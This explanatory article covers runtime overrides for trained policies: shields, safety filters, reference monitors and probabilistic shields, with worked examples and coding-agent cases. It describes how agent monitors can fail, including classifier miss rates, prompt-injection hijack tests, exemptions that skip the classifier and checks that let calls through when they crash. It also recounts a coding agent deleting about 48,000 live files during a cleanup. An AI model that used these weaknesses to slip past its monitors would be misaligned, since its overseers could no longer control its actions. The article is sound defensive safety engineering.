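# Runtime overrides for trained policies: shields, action filters and circuit breakers

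## What a runtime override is and where it can act

A trained policy is a mapping, learned from data or by trial and error, from what a system observes to what it does next. The controller that keeps a four-legged robot upright can be one, and so can a language model that reads a request and issues commands to a computer. A runtime override is any mechanism that blocks, replaces or redirects a trained policy's behaviour while it runs. Engineers build overrides for robots, vehicles and software agents, under names that include shield, safety filter, guardrail and circuit breaker.

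A policy works in a loop with its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual description from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At step t, the policy receives an observation s_t of its environment and picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). For a robot, the action is a command to its motors. For an agent built on a language model, the observation is text (the user's request, the contents of files, the results of earlier commands) and the action is usually a tool call, a structured request that a surrounding program carries out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's loop into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and places runtime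 shields and permission gates at the acting stage.

In both cases, the policy's action has to pass through something else, such as a motor driver or the program that runs the tool calls, before it affects the world. Most overrides act at this stage.

### Why override a policy instead of retraining it

One reason to use a runtime override is speed. Retraining takes data, computing time and new testing, whereas an administrator can add a line to a settings file and have it take effect within minutes.

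Another reason is that people often already know the important rules. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, which must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit. Engineers can write those requirements down exactly. Learning suits vaguer goals, such as getting there quickly while driving smoothly enough for the passenger.

The third reason is that nobody can read through a neural network's weights and establish that it will never run a red light. A shield is an override that permits only actions from which safety can still be maintained. Building one requires a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, but very little knowledge of how the policy works internally.

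Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, turn this into a formal separation between safety and performance. A safety filter is the continuous-control counterpart of a shield. They write it as a function φ(x, u), where x is the current state and u is the command the policy proposes. If u keeps the system inside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe, φ returns u unchanged. Otherwise, φ returns a different command that keeps it there. With a perfect filter, separate teams can design the policy without considering safety and the filter without considering the task, and the combination still reaches the best performance that safety allows.

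A perfect filter requires an exact calculation. Hsu and colleagues point out that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to systems with about six. Practical filters also block some safe actions, which makes the policy perform worse. Filtering a coding agent's actions is even harder, because nobody has an equation for how a company's servers and files respond to an arbitrary command.

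An instruction to the policy is not an override. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on its Claude language models. Instructions in a prompt influence which actions the model attempts, but the surrounding program enforces the permission rules regardless.

### The points of intervention

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's account, from September 2026, of a coding agent that deleted live files while cleaning up a test folder. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, 48,218 of them live. The account rests on one Reddit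 post, since deleted, so the details may be wrong. Still, the mechanism is ordinary enough to use as an example for each place where an override can act.

The earliest point at which an override can act is the list of available actions. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that gives the policy a list of safe actions before each choice. For the coding agent, the surrounding program might leave the deletion tool off the list. The agent has not yet picked a file, so the override can rule out all deletion but cannot tell a stale log from a live database unless something recomputes the list for each situation. Removing the tool also achieves little if the agent keeps a general command line, which can delete files too.

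An override can instead act after the policy proposes an action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' other arrangement, the shield comes after the policy and corrects an action only if it is unsafe. The override can then check the complete command, including the file path. In an example from Anthropic, a short script inspects the command, finds a forced recursive deletion (which removes a folder and everything under it) and returns a denial with a reason the model can read. The script neither approves nor denies a plain deletion of one file, which still goes through the normal permission checks. This kind of action filter is easy to understand and quick to run, but the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. A rule that permitted deletions inside the test folder could well have allowed the command that destroyed the live files.

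Several systems from late 2026 therefore move the check closer to the effect. *Tether* (2026) observes system calls, a running program's requests to the operating system, and infers from them what the command is actually doing, such as reading, copying or uploading. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls while the tool runs and can refuse a harmful one while letting harmless ones proceed. A monitor at this level can work out where each junction leads before the deletion happens. *Kairos* (2026) adds the option of holding an effect in a staging area and validating it when it would become permanent. A monitor that can suppress an effect and insert it afterwards enforces strictly more properties than one that can only allow an action or stop the run. The file's deletion could then wait until the end of the task, when it is clearer what the cleanup has touched.

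The next two places lie inside the language model. A model writes a command one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, so that the model cannot, for instance, write a path that begins outside the test folder. Because the constraint checks only the text of the path and not the disk, it can still allow a path that goes through a junction (a link to another folder) inside the test folder, and that junction can lead outside it.

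An override can act earlier still, before there is any text to read, on the model's activations, the vectors of internal values that the network computes at each layer and token. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, might detect that the model is about to do something destructive, and activation steering might change the values to make the model more likely to ask first. Steering changes the probability of an action but does not forbid it. It can also fail when the model misunderstands the situation. For example, if the model mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder, its activations may contain no sign of danger.

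Representation rerouting is a boundary case between training and runtime overrides. One round of fine-tuning makes the model's harmful internal states unusable, and no separate mechanism runs beside the model afterward. By a strict definition, this is training, but it belongs with the overrides because it takes effect during generation, disrupting harmful output as it starts.

Finally, an override can act on the whole run, by stopping it or handing it to a person. It can use evidence that no single action provides, such as a pattern of refused commands or a sudden burst of deletions. But it usually acts after something has happened. The cleanup TechRadar describes removed roughly 500 files a second, so a person who took ten seconds to respond to an alert would have found some 5,000 files gone. An automatic limit on deletions would have prevented more of the loss.

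### What a builder decides first

Wherever an override acts, its builder has to decide what the system must never do. A safety specification states this precisely, in a form that can be checked on a finite record of events. Alshiekh and colleagues define it formally as a specification for which every violating sequence of events has a beginning that no continuation can bring back into compliance. "Never delete a file outside the test folder" qualifies, since the first such deletion violates the rule regardless of what follows. "Finish the cleanup eventually" does not, because however long the agent has taken, it might still finish. "Never delete anything the user would miss" also fails, because no program can check it exactly.

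The builder must also anticipate harm early enough to prevent it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish failures from states in which failure has become unavoidable, such as when a drone is flying toward an obstacle too fast to turn away. File deletion can involve a similar risk, since erasing the backups does no immediate harm but leaves no way to recover from the next mistake. A shield's builder finds states where failure is unavoidable by solving a safety game, a mathematical model that treats the environment as the system's adversary.

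Many builders add a trained classifier for cases that exact rules can't cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sends riskier tool calls to a language model that decides whether the user authorised them. It makes sense to combine rules with a classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, an autonomous-driving company, deny recursive deletes outright in their settings and leave the remaining judgments to the classifier.

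Giving a check more evidence does not always improve its decisions. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When the engineers included both, performance on their test set fell. When they showed the classifier only tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the design. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether that name came from a real query or the agent made it up.

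Facts about the environment seem safer to add. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the repository's current status before any command that could discard uncommitted work. This status shows whether anyone has saved a copy of a file, and the classifier still doesn't receive the agent's account of why the file is unimportant. Such evidence still has to be true. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its rule correctly.

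The fallback action replaces the blocked one. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on some fallback, even if its designer never wrote one down. In Simplex, an older design from control engineering, the fallback is a simple trusted controller that takes over from the complex one. Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for a deletion, but not for a drone in the air. A builder might also replace the deletion with a move to a holding folder. Anthropic's system returns the denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. If a session accumulates three denials in a row or twenty in total, the system hands the session to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. *Kairos* adds that in systems that delay effects, the monitor must notify the agent when it refuses a held effect, or the agent will carry on as though the effect had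 taken place.

The last early decision is what should happen when the check itself fails, such as whether a file still gets deleted if the checking script crashes. A builder can easily get the wrong behaviour by default. In an older edition of Anthropic's documentation, a script blocked a call by finishing with exit code 2, and any other error code let execution continue, so a script with an ordinary bug let through every call it crashed on. Later versions let the builder choose blocking instead. Auto mode as a whole has a cautious fallback. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a session starts in manual mode, where a person approves actions, if the classifier is unavailable. Blocking a deletion does little harm, but a car on a motorway can't safely just stop, so it needs a fallback that still works when the check has failed.

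### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user with legitimate access who could run any program. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The idea applies almost unchanged when the untrusted component is a policy instead of a program.

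Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If a program can alter the mechanism, the checks are worthless, and if people can't test it completely, they have no grounds for certifying it. Any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.

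He applied the test to the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the day, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But these programs relied on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. The system was not safe from tampering either, since several teams had already broken in.

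Current agent overrides look uneven by the same standard. Claude Code's fixed deny rules do well on invocation because, according to Anthropic's documentation, they apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Auto mode's classifier does less well because file edits inside the project and a list of harmless tools bypass it to save time. By Anderson's reasoning, those exemptions are part of the security mechanism. Anthropic treats exemptions somewhat this way. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

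No language model can meet the size condition, so any override that uses one as a judge fails it. *AgentBouncer* intercepts actions at a level that is hard to bypass, but a language model decides on requests outside the preset profile, and its approval of one request can extend to everything under a given folder. *Agenra* instead has a small core with machine-checked proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Its users must still trust the compiler, the tool descriptions and the completeness of the policy, since a monitor can enforce only the rules it is given.

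Constrained decoding and activation steering may also not be invoked at all, because they run in the software that operates the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

### Reliability, bypassability and capability cost

The conditions concern how someone builds an override. Judging how well it works takes measurements, of which three recur throughout.

Reliability is how dependably an override prevents forbidden behaviour in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to defeat it. A shield's reliability can sometimes be proved, which leaves open whether the proof's assumptions hold. A classifier's reliability is measured by counting its errors. Anthropic first reported that auto mode let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a larger test, 1,053 paid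 testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The human figure may be too low, because the testers had none of their own work at stake and the company was testing its own product. Comparing auto mode with people is still appropriate, because an override should be judged against what it replaces, which here was a tired person approving prompts.

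Bypassability is how easily an outside attacker or the policy itself can deliberately obtain the forbidden behaviour despite the override. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that succeed, which depends heavily on how hard the attackers try and what other defences are present. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode. Because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, the result is weak evidence about the override. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the override more directly by inserting attacks into recorded coding sessions and counting those that the classifier missed. The miss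 rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment.

Capability cost is the useful performance lost to the override. It includes false blocks (interventions on acceptable behaviour), delay, and tasks that the policy can no longer finish. In the extreme case, a robot avoids collisions by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderate traffic and took the motorway exit instead. A useful combined measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly without breaking the safety specification, because policies that are reckless or too cautious to act score poorly on it.

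These quantities trade off against each other. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a quick yes-or-no judgment, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At that 0.4% rate, a session of 200 calls would still have about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. Whether that matters depends on the fallback. If each false block ended the session, few people would leave the override switched on, but when the agent can read the reason and try another way, a false block usually leads to a single retry.

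## Building a shield for a policy with discrete actions

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, a program can compute the shield in advance. The program takes a safety specification and an abstraction (a simplified, conservative model of how the environment can respond) and works out, for every situation the model covers, which actions leave a way to stay safe. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the standard construction for reinforcement learning, and most later shields change one part of it.

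The worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second either way. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A learned policy operates the valve and tries to save heating energy. It has to learn by trial because the designers don't know how energy use depends on the water level.

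### From written rules to a game

The builder starts by writing the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The tank's specification has four parts:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third line requires the valve to stay closed for two further steps after it changes from open to closed, which makes three seconds in total. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

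A standard algorithm then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads one event at a time and changes state by fixed rules. For the valve rules, the automaton only has to record the current setting and how long the valve has been in it. Any event that breaks a valve rule sends the automaton to an error state.

The abstraction is another automaton, which reads the same events but describes the environment. If the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the level one second later can be anything from 50 litres (1 in, 1 out) to 52 (2 in, none out). The abstraction has to include everything the real tank can do. It may also include things that never happen, and it doesn't need probabilities.

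The program combines the two automata into a safety game with two players, the environment and the system. At each turn the environment picks an observation, such as the new water level, and then the system picks an action. Modelling the environment as an opponent ensures that the shield works for every response the abstraction permits. Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification's automaton with a state of the abstraction. The system loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state while the environment has stayed within the abstraction.

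The tank's game has 602 states. One covers every violation of the specification, and another covers every case where the environment does something the abstraction rules out. The other 600 are consistent with six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds) at each of 100 water levels.

Next, the program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It can do this by elimination. It starts with W_0, which contains every state except the error state. It then removes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the system with no action leading back into the set:

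W_{i+1} = {g in W_i : for every observation l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in W_i}

Here δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g after observation l and action a. Removing some states can leave others without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until it removes no more states. The remaining states form the winning region W. The shield allows action a in state g after observation l only if δ(g, l, a) is in W.

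### The limits at 93 and 4 litres

The result for the tank is simple enough to check by hand. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. During that time up to 2 litres a second may flow in and there may be no outflow, so the level could rise by 6 litres. From 93 litres it would reach at most 99, which is below the limit, but from 94 it could reach 100 and violate the specification. The shield therefore blocks the policy from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

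Closing the valve risks emptying the tank, because nothing flows in for three seconds and up to 3 litres may flow out. From 4 litres the level falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 it could fall to 0. When the level gets too low, the shield forces the valve open and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. If inflow stayed at its minimum and outflow at its maximum, the level would never rise and the valve would never close, which would be safe but perhaps undesirable in a water heater.

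A level of 94 litres is still safe, so a rule that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open. The shield blocks that action because the elimination already ruled it out based on the states it could lead to.

Once the program has computed W, the builder can place the shield before or after the policy's choice. A shield placed before the choice gives the policy a list of safe actions, which has only one entry at 95 litres with the valve closed, so the policy must be able to work with a changing list. A shield placed after the choice works with an already trained policy, which needs no information about the shield. If a blocked action has several safe replacements, the basic version uses an arbitrary one that the builder fixes in advance. Alternatively, the policy can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. For training, the builder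 must also decide what reward or penalty a corrected action earns.

### Two proofs and the assumption behind them

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the shielded system never violates the specification and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. It holds because the program built W so that every state in it has, for each possible observation, an action that leads to another state in W. A system that starts in W can therefore stay there indefinitely and avoid the error state, which lies outside W.

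Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a safety violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield has this property by constructing an environment in which everything the abstraction permits has some chance of happening. If the shield blocks an action, taking that action in this environment would create a nonzero probability of a violation, whatever the policy did afterward. The real environment might be safer, but neither the abstraction nor the events so far rule out this one.

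Both results depend on the abstraction. If a fault raises the inflow to 3 litres a second, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102. The game also counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield therefore blocks nothing after the first observation that the abstraction rules out. That observation proves the abstraction is wrong, so it would be a good trigger for an alarm.

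An abstraction can also be too broad, which makes the shield block harmless actions. If the builder had assumed from the start that inflow could reach 3 litres a second, when it never exceeds 2, the shield would block opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. The tank would stay safe, and the interference would still be minimal relative to the model, but not relative to the real tank. The policy loses some capability, but the safety proof still holds, which it might not if the abstraction left something out.

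### Tests in simulated environments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulated environments. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15×9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the 15×9 grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best path.

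In the car experiment, a neural network steered a car around a block. The shield's only information about the car's position was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the car with a shield and no penalties never crashed and learned faster.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and, while it had enough oxygen, could not surface without divers. Shielding eliminated violations of these rules and left the score about the same. For the water tank, shielded learners reached the best policy much sooner than unshielded learners.

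These results show that a shield need not reduce performance and can speed up learning by preventing many failures. They provide little evidence about whether builders can write a correct abstraction for a messy physical system. The grid-world abstractions were exact. The *Seaquest* policy had to learn from the screen image, but its shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine's shield would depend on its instruments.

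### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield treats any possible violation as unacceptable, however unlikely. If a robot might slip on any tile, the shield could leave it unable to move, or there might be no winning region at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by adding probabilities to the model. For each action, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of a later violation, assuming that the policy makes the safest choices from then on.

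The shield compares this risk with that of the safest available action. It allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest available risk

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. The safest action always passes, so the policy never runs out of options.

If three actions have probabilities of staying safe of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, their risks are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. With δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable risk is 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, so only the safest action passes. If a builder instead applies δ to the probability of staying safe, the cut-off is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the first two actions pass. The same δ therefore permits about 0.1 percentage points more risk than the safest action under the first rule, and about 10 percentage points more under the second. Anyone reading a threshold in a shield's documentation needs to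 know whether it applies to the risk or to the probability of staying safe.

Under Jansen and colleagues' rule, if some action has no risk, any positive δ blocks every action that has even a tiny risk, so the shield becomes as strict as a classical one.

They tested the method on Pac-Man, where the shield had to keep the player away from ghosts. They first estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting their moves in small mazes, and then checked ten steps ahead in larger ones. These are the average results over 300 training episodes:

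| Maze and number of ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still kept the player alive longer, which raised the score. In a warehouse simulation, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

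In the experiments, the system also relaxed the shield when the player stopped making progress, by lowering δ until the player moved again. This avoids deadlock but means the system accepts more danger when the task is going badly.

### Risk that builds up over a run

A small risk at each step can become a large one over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the probability of completing 1,000 steps safely is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. For a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 steps safely, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

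Looking ahead does not remove the problem, because the calculation assumes that later choices will be safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of actions with random outcomes.) A policy faces two choices in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. It then faces an unavoidable 10% risk, and the limit for the whole run is 20%. At the first choice, taking the risky action and then the harmless one gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is within the limit. If the policy survives, the same calculation at the second choice again gives 19%. A shield that compares each figure with the limit therefore allows both risky actions, but a policy that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

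Heck and colleagues also prove that when the safety limit is a probability, no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends the policy left or right with equal probability, each side has one safe action and one fatal action, and the probability of a fatal action may be at most 50%. A policy that would take the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but one that would take it on both sides always takes a fatal action. A shield on the left cannot observe what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the fatal action on the left, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there. If it allows that action, it has to block the fatal action on the right, and so interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only on the right.

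The practical response is to accept a less permissive shield. Heck and colleagues' online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the policy proposed that keep the worst-case risk of the whole shield within the limit. It therefore blocks a choice the first time it comes up, even if it later allows it. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step, though seemingly more efficient, can let unsafe policies through.

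In one simulated drone delivery task, an unshielded policy that ignored safety had a 24% chance of crashing, above the 20% limit. A shield that allowed a fixed extra risk at each step let through every action, so the crash rate stayed at 24%. The classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the policy's choices. The online shield allowed 54% and kept the crash rate at 16%. It could answer about 700 queries a second even in the slowest test, so delay was not much of an obstacle, but it requires a complete and accurate model of the environment's probabilities.

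Another approach gives the run a risk budget. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) have the policy choose an action together with a budget for each state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one and each state's budget is at least the unavoidable risk there. In the left-or-right example, a policy with a 50% budget could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right. The expected budget is still 50%, but the shield can now treat the two sides differently.

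They prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe and that every safe policy has a division of the budget that the shield accepts. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the policy's actions. But somebody has to choose the budgets, so the shield is harder to attach to a policy that has already finished training.

### Too many states to check

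A program that computes a shield in advance has to examine every combination of state and action. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. This growth also limits exact safety filters for continuous control.

One remedy is to leave out of the model whatever does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, the uncollected dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Dropping them reduced Jansen and colleagues' model of one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. They also considered each ghost separately and ignored any too far away to reach the player within ten steps. Even so, the largest shield took around six hours to compute on a single processor core.

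Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, postpone the calculation until the system is running. ("Online" here means that the shield checks the near future during a run, while Heck and colleagues use the word for a shield that grows between episodes.) A service robot travelling down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to analyse the next junction, including every position other robots might have reached by then. It never has to examine junctions the robot does not visit, and it can handle a layout that nobody knew in advance.

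Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on how long the calculations for online shielding may take, so a robot that reaches a decision point before the calculation finishes must be able to wait safely. This rules out many vehicles and aircraft. The shield also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot may enter an area where every remaining action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points. If every step requires a decision, there is almost no time to calculate between decisions, and the method probably won't work.

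In tests on a two-player version of the game Snake, shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments their final policies behaved less safely than unshielded ones once the shield was removed. A builder who trains a policy with a shield should therefore expect to keep using the shield after training.

### Unknown dynamics

In many applications, nobody knows the probabilities that a shield needs. Heck and colleagues describe one approach, dynamic shielding, which learns an approximate safety model from experience while the policy is training. This model may omit dangers that have not yet occurred, so the shield is likely to be weakest early in training, when the policy is also most erratic.

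Even with plenty of data, it matters how the builder estimates probabilities from it. The simplest method takes observed frequencies as the true probabilities, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts. If an action has caused no crashes in ten trials, the estimated risk is zero. The method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 31% for the same data. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper end falls to about 0.4%.

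Their robust shield builds an interval like this for every transition and then plans for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true values, the guarantee holds in the real environment. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval needs a confidence level much higher than 95%, which makes it wider. The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Otherwise, no number of trials could prove that an unseen event never happens.

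Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on variants of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the required level wherever the program could build them. With little data they were overcautious, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were initially too wide for any shield to satisfy the specification. As the samples increased, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge.

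The measured safety rates come from only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to confirm a high safety level precisely, so the case for robust shields depends mainly on the proof. The proof requires samples of every action in every state that matters for safety, including the dangerous actions. A simulator can supply those samples, but the guarantee then covers the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the real system.

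Two related papers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for simpler rules. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies intervals to policies that learn from a fixed dataset. Its shield limits the worst-case risk of each action from the current state onward but ignores risks already taken, so risk can still accumulate as in Heck and colleagues' example. The paper also assumes that a sufficiently safe action always exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops that assumption. When no action meets the threshold, its shield allows actions whose safety is within a set margin of the safest action's.

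### States the shield cannot observe

The constructions so far assume that the shield has access to the true current state, but in practice sensors are imprecise and some facts are hidden. Suppose the tank's level gauge can be wrong by 2 litres in either direction. A reading of 92 could mean 94, so a shield that relies on the latest reading can only allow the valve to open when the gauge reads 91 litres or below. For the same reason, it can only allow the valve to close when the gauge reads 6 litres or above.

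More generally, the shield can keep track of every state consistent with what it has observed, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. Remembering earlier readings narrows the set of possible states, because the known flow rates limit how far the level could have moved. But the program now has to solve a game over sets of states, and a system with n states has up to 2^n − 1 such sets. Most of them would never arise, but partial observation still makes the size problem much worse. Carr, Jansen and colleagues extended shielding to partially observable environments in 2023, and Heck and colleagues list this as an active area of research.

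### Shield tools in 2026

For years, anyone using a shield had to combine specialist verification software with a separate learning program by hand. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe TempestPy, a Python library that removes much of this work. TempestPy builds on Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments.

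The user supplies a model of the environment in the PRISM language, a safety property and a risk threshold. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. A wrapper around the learning environment then either hides unsafe actions from the policy or replaces them after the policy chooses them. If no action meets the threshold, the version that hides actions offers the least risky ones. In the version that replaces actions, the user defines the fallback, such as braking or doing nothing. The library can also treat random events as an opponent's moves and plan for the worst case, as in the original safety games.

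In a grid world where a robot could slip into lava, a robot with a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded robot eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In another grid, a shield with a threshold of zero let a robot learn to reach its goal while avoiding a patrolling adversary, which the unshielded robot failed to do. Each result is an average of five runs.

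Pranger and Könighofer say that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. However, they define an action's risk by assuming that the safest possible actions follow it. A threshold of 20% would therefore allow both risky actions in Heck and colleagues' example, for a total risk of 27.1%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem because the policy never takes a risk that could accumulate.

The user must also write a function that translates the policy's observations into states of the model. A mistake there could make the shield look up the risks for the wrong state, and the proof would not reveal it. For the grid worlds that come with TempestPy, the software avoids this problem by generating the model from the environment. For other environments, the user has to build the model and keep it small, because Tempest still lists every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add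 more compact representations and automatic translation for robotics simulators.

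## Filtering the actions of a continuous controller

The water tank's valve has two settings, so a program can check both in every state. A steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, and so can a vehicle's position and speed, so there are too many combinations to list. A safety filter for continuous control therefore uses equations of motion. It can also adjust a command slightly, whereas a shield has to swap one action for another.

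### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

The basic design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller runs the machine as long as the machine stays in a region from which a simple, trusted controller can recover it. Safety depends only on the simple controller, the region and the switch between the two controllers, so the complex controller can have any number of mistakes.

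*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for learned policies. A monitor compares the current state with a safe set, Ω. This set contains no harmful states, and the fallback controller can keep the system inside it forever as long as disturbances stay within a stated range. The motors receive the fallback controller's command on the boundary of Ω and the policy's command everywhere else.

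In one example, a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² is travelling at 6 m/s towards an obstacle 8 m away, under a policy that never brakes. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 3.6 m here, so the filter does nothing for the first 4.4 m and then applies full braking.

The US Air Force has used an override of this kind on the F-16 fighter since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy, but it has the same parts. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the monitor predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. The fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull upward. It starts at the last instant so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. Pilots can also override the system.

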